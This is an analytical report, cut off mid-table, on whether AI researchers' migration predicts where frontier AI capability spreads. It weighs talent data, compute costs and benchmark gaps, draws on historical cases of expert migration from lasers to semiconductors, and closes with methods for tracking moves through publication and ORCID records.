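# Does researcher migration predict where frontier AI capability will spread?

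## The forecasting question and what a good answer needs

A frontier AI model is one that is close to the best in the world at a given date. Few companies can build one. Most are in the United States, and most of the rest are in China. Diffusion is the spread of the ability to build these models to other companies and countries. Governments want to predict diffusion because a country that expects a rival to have such models in two years will plan differently from one that expects it to take ten.

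People who have built frontier models take what they know with them when they change employer (mobility) and, in some cases, country (migration). If capability spreads this way, a record of who went where should be one early sign of which labs and countries will reach the frontier next.

The headline figures for China do not fit that idea neatly. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. It takes the country where researchers earned their undergraduate degree as their country of origin and compares it with where they work now. By this measure, China has a net loss of 1,729 researchers and the United States a net gain of 2,145. Yet the share of the sample working in China rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the American share fell from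 46% to 34%. Chinese models also climbed the rankings, and in July 2026 the benchmarking platform Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, third in the world, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

A country can lose researchers and still increase its share of them if it trains new ones faster than they leave. Researchers with Chinese first degrees made up 57% of the 2025 sample, and 69% of them worked in China. Multiplying the two gives 39% of the sample, nearly all of the 41% who worked in China. The equivalent figures for 2022 were 26% and 27%, so arrivals from other countries of origin explain almost none of the rise.

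Carnegie's net figure is also a difference between two stocks, the numbers of people at one date. A forecaster needs flows, the numbers who arrive or leave in a given period. Someone who left China for a doctorate fifteen years ago still counts as a loss in 2025. Someone who went home after years at an American lab is counted the same as someone who never left, even though the returnee may matter most.

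### What a frontier model takes

Building a frontier model takes people, data, money and compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Most of the money goes to compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, or about eightyfold every five years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, examined the share-listing documents of two Chinese developers and found that both spent more on research and development compute than on staff. MiniMax spent $142 million on this compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025.

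Companies spend less on staff than on compute, but staff decide how the compute is used. Denain and Wu explain in an analysis for Epoch AI that the training run for a released model is the last step of a long search. Before that run, a company pays for experiments at several sizes, synthetic data and models it never releases. A researcher who already knows which ideas failed can spare a new employer part of that search.

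A lab with money can often buy the other inputs, including data and, if export controls allow, chips. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) notes that one data supplier, Scale AI, served OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time. Tacit know-how is harder to buy because people cannot easily write it down and learn it mostly by working beside someone who has it. Post-training, the tuning that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, seems to involve a good deal of it. Fletcher and Khan mapped the careers of about 60 people across some 40 organisations and found that several who had led post-training of OpenAI's GPT-4o went on to found Thinking Machines Lab from October 2024. Three of them returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. The study does not test whether these moves made either lab's models better or worse.

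Secret knowledge is not always tacit, and outsiders sometimes work it out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the outline of its design, but within seven months they had a program that scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team also used roughly half the compute, so missing know-how may account for only part of the gap.

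### Cause, order and coincidence

Anyone who holds that researcher moves "predict" capability could have three different things in mind.

The boldest claim is that researchers' moves cause capability to spread. A new researcher helps a lab avoid some dead ends, so the lab produces a strong model sooner than it otherwise would have. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) takes up this idea by treating AI as a capability that circulates between firms as workers change jobs. The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how the same lab would have developed without its new recruits. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which an outside event moves some people and leaves others in place for reasons unrelated to what they go on to build.

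Moves may instead come before capability without causing it, because researchers follow money and compute. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. A lab that has just raised a large sum will hire people and order chips in the same months. Outsiders may notice the hiring first, since new staff update their profiles and chip contracts often stay private. The hiring would then precede a strong model even if the chips accounted for nearly all of the model's capability.

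Researchers may instead move home because AI capability there is already strong. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at Carnegie, told the business news site KrASIA that five or ten years ago a researcher had to go to the United States to do the best work, whereas China in 2025 offered "lots of opportunities to work at the forefront of AI". Ant Group, Kuaishou and other Chinese companies ran recruiting booths at NeurIPS to find returnees. The same article also describes a researcher whose move came first. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI well before Kimi K3. Both can happen in one country, and an annual count of returnees doesn't separate them.

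Researcher migration can help a forecaster even if it doesn't cause capability to spread. If money drives both the hiring and the models, hiring is still an early sign, provided the money isn't visible sooner. A government considering visa restrictions needs migration to be a cause, since blocking the hires would leave the money and the chips where they were. If researchers mostly move after capability has spread, the signal comes too late to help either.

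### What a forecaster has to specify

A forecast needs to specify whether it is about labs or countries. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the turn of 2021. Their departure created a second frontier lab but left the number of researchers in the United States unchanged, so it should count in a forecast about labs but not in one about countries. Countries are also awkward units. Epoch AI's table of models lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom, so whether Britain already counts as a frontier country depends on how one reads that entry.

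**The threshold.** In spring 2026, DeepSeek could be placed two months or eight months behind the leaders, depending on the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. On CAISI's own suite, which includes private tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's model solved 74% of a public set of software problems, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the gap was much wider on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, where they scored 44% and 78%.

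Other measures give different results. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, with no obvious way to convert it into months. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed on it by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Results also depend on the date. Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth by mid-September because newer models had overtaken it. A fixed score also becomes outdated, because the top score on the Epoch index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

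A good answer should name a measure and a maximum lag. A limit of seven months behind the best model on CAISI's tests would exclude DeepSeek V4 Pro but include Z.ai's GLM-5.2, while a twelve-month limit would include both. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar to an American model from the previous December. Downloading someone else's model should not count. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, but running one does not show that a country can build one.

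A signal has to be visible before the model it predicts. Carnegie published in September 2026 using a sample from a December 2025 conference, and that nine-month delay is longer than the average gap between the two countries it compares. Lead times can also be long. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and the company released its first GLM model in 2021, five years before GLM-5.2. A forecaster who sets no time limit can eventually count almost any move as a success.

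Migration data take effort to collect, so they should predict better than simpler methods do. The simplest is to assume that the current leader stays in front. Every model at the top of Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, so this assumption would have been right throughout that period. The harder question is which other countries will come within the stated lag. For that, the obvious alternative to migration data is compute. Epoch AI calls compute the biggest factor in who can compete, and doubts that copied know-how makes up for having a tenth as much.

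Migration is one of several possible predictors. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) raises the possibility that publication counts run ahead of capability but does not test the link. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that countries tend to move into topics close to those they already do well, so a country's past research would be a fair guide to its future strengths. Capability can also spread without anyone moving. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

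### Precision, recall and the base rate

Three quantities describe how well a yes-or-no signal performs. Precision is the share of places showing the signal that go on to reach the threshold. Recall is the share of places reaching the threshold that showed the signal beforehand. The base rate is the share of all candidate places that reach the threshold, whether or not they showed the signal.

People tend to quote recall as if it were precision. The invented numbers below show how much the two can differ. Suppose that 50 countries are candidates and 3 of them will reach the threshold within the chosen period, a base rate of 6%. A migration signal, such as an unusual inflow of researchers from frontier labs, appears in 80% of the countries that will reach the threshold and in 15% of those that will not. The table gives the expected number of countries in each group, which is why it contains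 fractions.

| Invented example | Will reach the threshold | Will not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shows the signal | 2.40 | 7.05 | 9.45 |
| Does not show it | 0.60 | 39.95 | 40.55 |
| Total | 3 | 47 | 50 |

Precision is 2.40 divided by 9.45, or about 25%. In general, with recall *r*, base rate *b* and false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A signal that catches four-fifths of the successes is thus wrong about three out of four of the countries it picks out. It is still informative, because a country with the signal has a 25% chance of qualifying, compared with 6% for all countries and 1.5% for those without it. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 30%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 15% to 5% would increase it to 51%. Precision also depends on the threshold for qualifying. If the threshold were loose enough for 10 of the 50 countries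 to qualify, the original signal would have a precision of 57%. Two analysts with identical migration data can therefore report very different success rates because they define the frontier differently.

The value of the migration signal also depends on how much it adds to other predictors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the six countries with the most compute include all three that will succeed. Predicting success for all six gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. If, within the six, the migration signal still appeared in 80% of the countries that succeed and 15% of those that don't, it would raise precision to 84% and be well worth using. If researchers go where the compute is, all six countries would show the signal and it would add nothing to the prediction.

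Real cases are scarcer than the example suggests. With three successes, recall can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so one surprise can change the conclusion. DeepSeek may be such a surprise. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes it as a frontier lab with an entirely domestic staff, many of whom never studied or worked at a university abroad, so a signal that relied on returnees would probably have missed it. There are more labs than countries, so it is more practical to test the idea on labs first.

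### The kinds of data

No dataset covers everyone, and if the people missing differ systematically from those included, the result is selection bias. Earlier technologies provide completed cases, such as the emigration of the meteorologist Syono's students to the United States, which *The First Compute Arms Race* links to the spread of computer weather forecasting. Publication records (bibliometric data) let analysts infer a move when an author's listed affiliation changes. ORCID, a free register that gives each researcher a permanent identifier, lists the education and jobs its members choose to enter. Profiles on LinkedIn and similar sites cover people in industry who seldom publish. Author lists from conferences and model reports link named people to specific work and dates. Studies of return migration follow the same people over time, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) did when it traced 675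 authors from NeurIPS 2019 to see whether Chinese researchers in the United States had gone home. Hiring records show where labs plan to grow, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise.

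## What happened when experts in earlier technologies moved

Lasers, industrial chemistry, memory chips and computer weather forecasting each began in a few places and later spread. Sociologists, economists and historians have traced where the experts went, so we can compare their moves with what the receiving laboratories, firms and countries did afterward.

### The TEA laser and written instructions

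In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970, when it was openly published. The laser was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

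By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed staff at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. He met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

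Fuller instructions would have been of limited help, because the laboratories with working lasers did not know which details mattered. One of them sent out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a British group found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

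Some scientists also withheld knowledge by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, and visitors seldom knew what to ask. Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge broadly enough to include both what scientists cannot put into words and what they have not written down.

The pattern of contacts gives less support for forecasting from job changes. Collins mapped twelve links through which laboratories got the information they used to build their first lasers. Only four involved someone moving for a long period. A complete register of who worked where would have missed the other eight, which were visits and telephone calls. Collins also allows that a laboratory could have reinvented the laser unaided. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version.

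### Émigré chemists and mathematicians

Collins showed that contact with experts mattered, but evidence from seven laboratories can't measure how much a country gains when experts arrive. Comparing countries that attract many experts with those that attract few doesn't measure this reliably either, because experts tend to go where their field is already growing. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments.

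In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) covers the 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities. Ninety-three lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. The study compares the 60 classes of technology in which these émigrés held American patents with 106 classes in which only other German or Austrian academic chemists did.

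The difference-in-differences method compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Before 1933, American inventors received an average of 149 patents a year in each émigré class and 218 in each comparison class. Afterwards, the averages were 287 and 249. The émigré classes gained 138 patents a year and the comparison classes 30, a difference of 108. These counts exclude the émigrés' own patents. After allowing for the age of each class, foreign patenting and agreements between firms to pool patents, Moser and colleagues estimated the additional gain at 75 patents a year, or 31% of the average in the comparison classes.

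That estimate would be too high if the émigrés picked fields in America that were about to grow anyway. To deal with this, Moser and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that influences which fields the émigrés worked in but, by assumption, affects American patenting in no other way. Their instrument was whether a dismissed chemist had patented in the class before 1933, when nobody was choosing a speciality with exile in mind. This method gave a larger estimated gain of 71%. One possible reason is that émigrés to America were at a disadvantage, because British universities had taken many of the most prominent scientists and anti-Semitism kept others out of the best American posts.

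Both figures depend on the two groups of classes having followed similar trends before 1933. When Moser and colleagues let each class follow its own earlier trend, the yearly estimates became much less precise and many were no longer statistically significant. The estimates based on the dismissed chemists' old fields also shrank, which suggests the headline gains may be too high.

The gain was slow, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s, some twenty years after the first dismissals. It came mainly from the many American inventors who entered the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. American inventors who already worked in those fields did not become more productive.

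The evidence on Soviet émigré mathematicians is less encouraging. Borjas and Doran (2012), as summarised by Moser and colleagues, compared American mathematicians whose specialities overlapped with the émigrés' with American mathematicians in other specialities. Those in the overlapping specialities published less after the émigrés arrived. This may be because journal space and other resources were fixed in the short run, so one person's paper displaced another's.

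The two results conflict on what happens to people already in the field, because established chemists maintained their output while established mathematicians produced less. The results are compatible on total output, since Borjas and Doran concentrated on incumbents and the gain in chemistry came from entrants. The type of output also matters, because a patent office can grant as many patents as there are qualifying inventions, while a journal has limited pages.

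Waldinger studied the German departments that the dismissed scientists had left. Moser and colleagues report that he found worse outcomes for doctoral students in those departments, and a large, lasting fall in research output because later hires were weaker. He found no sign that the remaining scientists became less productive because an eminent colleague had left. In both countries, then, much of the effect of a senior scientist's move came through other people's later decisions to join a field or a department. A forecaster who sees a senior researcher move should probably watch who joins the field or department afterwards.

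### Migrant inventors and new national strengths

The chemists' case concerns one country that was already rich and scientifically strong. To judge whether arrivals generally precede new strengths, a forecaster needs evidence from many countries, including those where experts arrived and nothing came of it. *Migrant Inventors and the Technological Advantage of Nations* (Bahar, Choudhury and Rapoport, 2020) comes closest to testing this, covering 95 countries and 651 technologies over two decades, 1990 to 2000 and 2000 to 2010.

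**The measure.** A country's advantage in a technology is the technology's share of the country's patent applications divided by its share of the world's:

advantage = share of the country's applications / share of the world's applications

In 1990, skates, skis and related goods made up 3.25% of patent applications by Austrian inventors and 0.14% of applications worldwide, so Austria's score, the ratio of the two shares, was about 23. A score above 1 means a country specialises in the technology to some degree. Bahar and colleagues count a "take-off" when a country with no applications in a technology reaches a score of at least 1 ten years later. To exclude flukes, they also require that the country had no applications in the preceding years and stays above 1 in the following years.

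Scoring above 1 on this measure requires much less than frontier capability. A country whose inventors filed 1,000 patent applications in 1990 would have needed only two for skates. The score measures how much a country concentrates on a technology, so a small country can score highly while remaining far behind the leaders.

**The regression.** For each country and technology that started the decade at zero, Bahar and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

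take-off = *β* · asinh(*M*) + *γ* · asinh(*E*) + controls

*M* is the number of inventors living in the country who came from places that already specialised in the technology. *E* is the number of the country's own inventors living in such places. The function asinh behaves much like a logarithm but works when the number is zero. The controls include trade, foreign investment, and a separate allowance for each country and each technology in each decade, so the result is not distorted if a country was rich or well run in the 1990s, or if a technology was booming everywhere.

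Take-offs occurred in only 2.2% of the 105,304 cases that started from zero. Bahar and colleagues report that doubling the number of relevant immigrant inventors raised the chance by 0.51 percentage points, or about 23% of the base rate. This seems to overstate their result. The estimated *β* is 0.0050, and doubling a number raises its logarithm by only 0.69, so the increase should be about 0.35 points, or 16% of the base rate. The average case had 24 such inventors, so doubling the number would add only 24 people. The country's own inventors abroad had no reliable effect once the regression included both groups.

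Inventors may move to a country because they can see that a technology is about to grow quickly there, so Bahar and colleagues used two instruments. One is the number of migrants of all kinds from the same countries thirty years earlier, since people often settle where compatriots already live. The other predicts the flow of inventors between two countries from the number the first sends elsewhere and the number the second receives from elsewhere. With either instrument, the effect was two to three times as large as in the simpler estimate. The published range is a 50% to 60% increase for a doubling, which the same correction reduces to between 35% and 43%. The margins of error overlap with those of the simpler estimate, so the data do not establish that the true effect is larger.

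Bahar and colleagues also found that immigrant inventors from countries with no patents in a technology did not make a take-off more likely, which is what one would expect if migrants were bringing specific knowledge. A second check is less reassuring than they suggest. They replaced the real numbers of migrants with random ones 500 times, in two ways. When they shuffled the real numbers between countries, the estimate for immigrants still differed significantly from zero in more than half the runs. With invented numbers, it did so in almost 40% of runs, when a method that treated chance correctly would give about 5%. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from the way the variable combines migrants with the list of countries that specialise in each technology.

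The raw figures can be used to judge the signal by precision and recall. The table splits the cases in each decade at the median number of relevant immigrant inventors, adjusted for population. The last column assumes that the split produced two groups of equal size.

| Decade | Take-off rate below the median | Take-off rate above the median | Share of all take-offs that were above the median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
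| 1990–2000 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 80% |
| 2000–2010 | 2.3% | 5.7% | 71% |

A forecaster who picked every case above the median would have caught most of the take-offs, but even in the better decade, about 94 of every 100 picks would have been wrong. The table has no controls, so some of this modest success comes from richer countries having both more migrants and more patents.

The results also apply more clearly to countries new to a technology than to those catching up in one they already have. For countries that already had some patents, the instruments were too weak to support any conclusion about growth. In the raw data, countries with more migrant inventors grew faster in the 1990s and slower in the 2000s. In AI, China resembles the countries that were catching up, since it has had an active research community for years.

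### Using careers to predict a country's next fields

Bahar and colleagues looked for an association in past data and did not test forecasts on held-out cases. In *The Research Space*, Guevara, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) made forecasts and scored them. They used the Google Scholar profiles of 319,049 researchers to map science, placing two fields close together if the same people publish in both. For example, 46.6% of researchers with at least two papers in molecular biology had also published in clinical biochemistry, but only 0.95% had published in economics.

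To predict which fields a country will enter, they gave each field a score:

score = closeness to fields where the country is active / closeness to all fields

Guevara and colleagues built a map of research fields from publications up to 2010. A country active in most of a field's neighbours on the map scores highly for that field. The team then checked which fields people, organisations and countries entered afterwards, and ran the same test with an existing map that links fields through citations.

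Accuracy here is the chance that a field which was later entered ranks above one that was not, so guessing at random gives 0.5.

| Entering a new field | Map from careers | Map from citations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Individuals | 0.896 | 0.803 |
| Organisations | 0.715 | 0.687 |
| Countries | 0.682 | 0.682 |

Career data improved the forecasts a good deal for individuals and a little for organisations, but not at all for countries. Guevara and colleagues also tried to predict when a country with a small or middling presence in a field would develop a strong one. Career data did slightly better than citation data in these tests, by 0.015 and 0.024, but neither difference was statistically significant.

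The map records which fields a person has published in but not whether they changed country, so it does not test migration. It does show that information about people can be useful for forecasting organisations but redundant for forecasting countries, where many careers average out. Guevara and colleagues also note that the map leaves out cost. A university can expand in economics by hiring, but to expand in particle physics it also needs an accelerator.

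### Learning by hiring in semiconductors

Firms that want a rival's know-how can hire the rival's engineers. Economists call this learning by hiring. Much of the evidence comes from the semiconductor industry, partly because its engineers patent often and patents list the earlier inventions they build on.

Song (2000), in *Technological Catching-Up of Korea and Taiwan In the Global Semiconductor Industry*, searched American patents for engineers who had first patented for a company in the United States and later for one in Korea or Taiwan. After he removed false matches, 28 engineers remained. The 82 patents they filed after moving cited 572 earlier patents. Song matched each cited patent with one of the same type and date that the engineer had not cited. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's old employer significantly more often than the matched ones did. The engineers had no significant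 tendency to draw on other firms in the region they had left, so the knowledge they took with them seems to have come from their own workplace.

Twenty-eight engineers is a small sample, and it leaves out anyone who moved and never patented again. An engineer who keeps working on the same problem also tends to cite a former employer's patents, whether or not any new colleague learns from the engineer. The citations show that knowledge travelled, but not that it made the new employer competitive.

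Song used interviews and company records. In 1983, Samsung entered the advanced memory chip business and opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where it hired Korean engineers from IBM, Intel and other American firms. Six months after announcing its entry, it had mastered the design and production of a 64-kilobit memory chip. In 1989, 14 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had worked abroad. Another 14 had foreign degrees but no experience at an American company, and the other eight had neither studied nor worked abroad.

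Samsung had other advantages besides the returnees. Korean chipmakers signed 101 technology licences between 1983 and 1988. Equipment makers gave Samsung full technical support because it was the first memory chip company to use their machines for larger silicon wafers. Samsung also spent 12.6% of its sales on research in 1987. Eleven years after entering the business, it became the first company to develop a 256-megabit chip. Nobody can say how much later this would have happened without the returnees.

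In Taiwan, some of the hiring clearly followed growth. The government founded a research institute in 1973, licensed foreign technology through it and spun off companies. Engineers did not return from the United States in large numbers until the late 1980s, when investment and incomes were already rising. By 1998 returnees had founded 109 of the 222 Taiwanese companies in the country's main science park, and many kept up their ties with Silicon Valley. Song studied Korea and Taiwan because both caught up. Both had hired experienced engineers from abroad, which is evidence about recall. Estimating precision, the share of countries hiring such engineers that caught up, would require a list of countries that hired them and failed.

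Hiring an expert transfers more knowledge to some firms than to others. *Learning-by-hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to transfer when the hiring firm was less tied to its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core business. Size may also matter, since *Markets for Inventors* (Palomeras and Melero, 2010) cites earlier work in which larger start-ups learned less from the people they hired. An engineer's arrival should therefore be a better predictor that capability will spread when a young firm is entering a new area than when an established firm is adding to a large team.

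A firm that loses an engineer can also learn from the firm that hires them. According to *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, semiconductor firms became more likely to cite another firm's patents after losing employees to it. Former colleagues presumably stay in touch, or at least start to follow each other's work. A forecaster who treats each departure as a one-way transfer of knowledge will miss what the original firm learns.

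#### Liang Mong-song

The career of the chip engineer Liang Mong-song shows how far hiring can take a company and where equipment becomes the limit. Liang worked for about 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making chips for other firms. He left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued to protect its trade secrets, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung had begun mass-producing 14-nanometre chips (smaller numbers denote more advanced chips), a few months before TSMC's comparable process was ready. In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest maker of chips for other firms, which was producing its own 14-nanometre chips by the end of 2019.

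The next steps were harder. Chipmakers normally produce the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. SMIC instead used older machines and exposed some layers several times, which raises costs and tends to spoil more chips. Its 7-nanometre chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, five years after TSMC started making chips of that class.

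Tracking Liang's moves would have identified two companies that went on to make rapid progress, but his career is famous because they did. Engineers whose new employers made little progress get less attention. Both companies also had thousands of other engineers and very large budgets. The case is better evidence that equipment matters, since Liang made slower progress with the same experience where the best machines were unavailable.

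### Weather forecasts and early computers

One comparison with AI is computer weather forecasting, where both people and computing power were scarce. In 1950 a group linked to Princeton produced the first forecasts by computer. *The First Compute Arms Race* describes how five countries turned that experiment into a routine service.

| Country | First computer dedicated to weather forecasting | First routine computer forecasts |
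|---|---:|---:|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 |

Sweden's early lead in computer weather forecasting owed much to the return of Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had run meteorology departments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Chicago and had helped raise money for the Princeton group. After the war the Swedish government created a chair for him in Stockholm, and he invited former colleagues to join him as visitors. But Sweden also had its own computers. A Swedish state board decided to build them after American officials signalled in 1948 that they would restrict computer exports, and the second drew heavily on the Princeton design. The national weather service was sceptical, so Rossby persuaded the air force to pay for computer time. The air force used live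 computer forecasts during military exercises in September 1954.

Japan had experts in numerical weather prediction several years before it had a computer that could produce routine forecasts. Shigekata Syono's group in Tokyo was publishing on the subject by 1950. One of his students, Kanzaburo Gambo, spent 1952 to 1954 at Princeton and came back to start a monthly seminar for researchers and government forecasters. The group worked with a slow electromechanical calculator and a grant from a newspaper. Routine numerical forecasts began only in 1959, when the meteorological agency installed an IBM computer. Anyone who had predicted from Gambo's return that Japan would develop this capability would have been right, but could have been five years early. Almost a dozen of Syono's students emigrated during the 1950s and early 1960s. This was a real loss, but Japan still became the third of the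 five countries to produce routine numerical forecasts.

Britain looks like an exception. It had expertise and bought a computer in the same year as Japan, but took six years longer to begin routine computer forecasts. Its computer was much weaker, performing 300 calculations a second compared with 12,000 for Japan's, according to *The First Compute Arms Race*. The head of the British programme also preferred a type of model that needed more computing power. In 1965 the weather service got a far faster machine and a new director, who announced that routine forecasts would begin within a month and overruled staff who wanted another six to twelve months. Because both changes came in the same year, the effect of the machine can't be separated from the effect of the management.

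In four of the five countries, routine computer weather forecasts began in the year the computer arrived, though five countries are too few for statistical conclusions. Experts' moves match the start dates much less closely. Rossby's return to Sweden and Gambo's to Japan help explain why those countries were ready to use a computer when they got one.

### What carries over to AI

Most of these cases involved few people. Moser and colleagues attribute a large change in American chemistry to 26 émigrés, and the average case in the patent study had 24 relevant immigrant inventors. If AI is similar, national totals in the thousands will mostly count people whose moves make little difference to frontier capability. A short list of researchers who have trained frontier models, with the dates they moved, should be more informative, although with so few people, coincidences could be mistaken for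 patterns.

The conditions for learning by hiring also seem to fit AI start-ups, which have few established habits and often recruit people with knowledge that nobody else there has. They fit less well when a large lab adds one more specialist to a team of hundreds.

The time scales in these cases are harder to apply to AI. The patent study uses a ten-year horizon, the chemists' effect peaked after about twenty years, and Samsung took eleven years to reach the frontier, whereas Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by months. Even if migration predicts where capability spreads over a decade, it may be of little use to a government forecasting the next two years.

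Outsiders can also learn more about AI from public sources than the British laboratories could about the TEA laser. Researchers post papers and code within days of finishing them, and some companies release open-weight models. A group that copies a method can test its version on public benchmarks and try again the same week, and so find some of the missing details by experiment. This should make personal contact less important than it was in 1971, but it still matters. Outsiders can learn little from a downloaded model about the data or the failed training runs behind it, and frontier companies have the same reasons as Collins's physicists to leave details out of what they publish.

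Compute is probably the greatest difference between these cases and frontier AI. A TEA laser cost no more than £2,000, so know-how was nearly all a laboratory lacked. A frontier training run costs far more than most institutions can afford, which makes weather forecasting and chipmaking closer parallels. Limited compute could also change what a new arrival adds. Chemistry gained from the émigrés because many other people followed them into the field. In a lab whose chips are already fully in use, a newcomer's project may instead displace a colleague's, much as Soviet émigrés may have displaced American mathematicians in the journals.

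Politics forced the émigré chemists to leave, whereas AI researchers usually choose where to go. Someone who joins an AI lab may know about plans unknown to outsiders, so the move could help a forecaster even if it contributes little to the lab's later success.

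## Tracking moves through publications and ORCID records

A forecaster can use researchers' moves only if something records them. Scientific papers are the largest such record, and the ORCID register is a smaller one. Analysts have used both to estimate how many researchers move between countries, with most estimates covering all fields of science.

### From papers to moves

*The many faces of mobility* (Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in detail. It uses the Web of Science, an index of scholarly papers that has linked each author to a particular address since 2008, and covers nearly 16 million people who published between 2008 and 2015.

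The first step is to work out which papers belong to the same person. Names alone are not enough. Stephen Porter's *Understanding ORCID adoption among academic researchers* (2025) cites a count of nearly 50,000 papers in the medical index PubMed under two surnames, Smith and Zhang. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues used an algorithm that compares papers and gives points for a shared e-mail address, co-authors, funding, subject, citations and employer. It assigns papers to the same author when they score enough points.

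The algorithm treats a shared employer as evidence that two papers have the same author, so it is more likely to split a researcher who changes jobs into two authors, neither of whom appears to have moved. It also tends to split authors with East Asian names. Both errors hide moves, and both can affect data on AI researchers, since more than half of those in Carnegie's 2025 sample had first degrees from China. Setting a minimum of five or ten papers per author removes many of the fragments but also removes real people who publish little.

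The next step is to put each author's affiliations in order by year. This method treats the country on the first paper as the country of origin, whereas Carnegie uses the country of the first degree. A researcher might earn a first degree in Beijing, first publish during a doctorate in California and then return to China. Carnegie would record no move, because it compares first degree with current workplace, but the publication method would record an American researcher emigrating to China.

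The analyst then needs a rule for what counts as a move. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues compare the countries on a person's papers in one publishing year with those in the next year that person published. They distinguish 15 combinations, depending on whether two countries appear in different years, on different papers in the same year, or together on one paper, and use these to define four classes of researcher.

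| Class | Pattern of countries | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Not mobile | One country throughout | 15,335,327 | 96.3% |
| Migrant | One country replaces another | 162,519 | 1.0% |
| Directional traveller | Adds a country later and keeps the first | 213,810 | 1.3% |
| Non-directional traveller | More than one country from the first year | 219,565 | 1.4% |

Travellers make up 73% of mobile researchers. Some divide their time between two jobs, while others are on a short visit or hold an honorary title. Counting them all as migrants would almost quadruple the number of migrants.

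Other studies handle double affiliations differently. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the affiliation that each author lists first, and records a move when the same new institution comes first on two papers in a row. *Towards a Global Scientific Brain* (Sugimoto, Robinson-Garcia and Costas, 2016) keeps each person's two most common affiliations and treats them as a link between two places.

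The last step is to count, for each pair of countries and each year, the people who moved from the first to the second. A country's net flow is its arrivals minus its departures.

### One career under two rules

A hypothetical researcher, Chen, illustrates how much the rule matters. Chen finishes a doctorate in China and takes a job at an American university in late 2019, while keeping an honorary post at the Chinese university. In early 2023, Chen returns to China to join an AI company. The company lets Chen publish one paper that year and none afterwards.

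| Year | Papers | Countries, in the order listed |
|---|---:|---|
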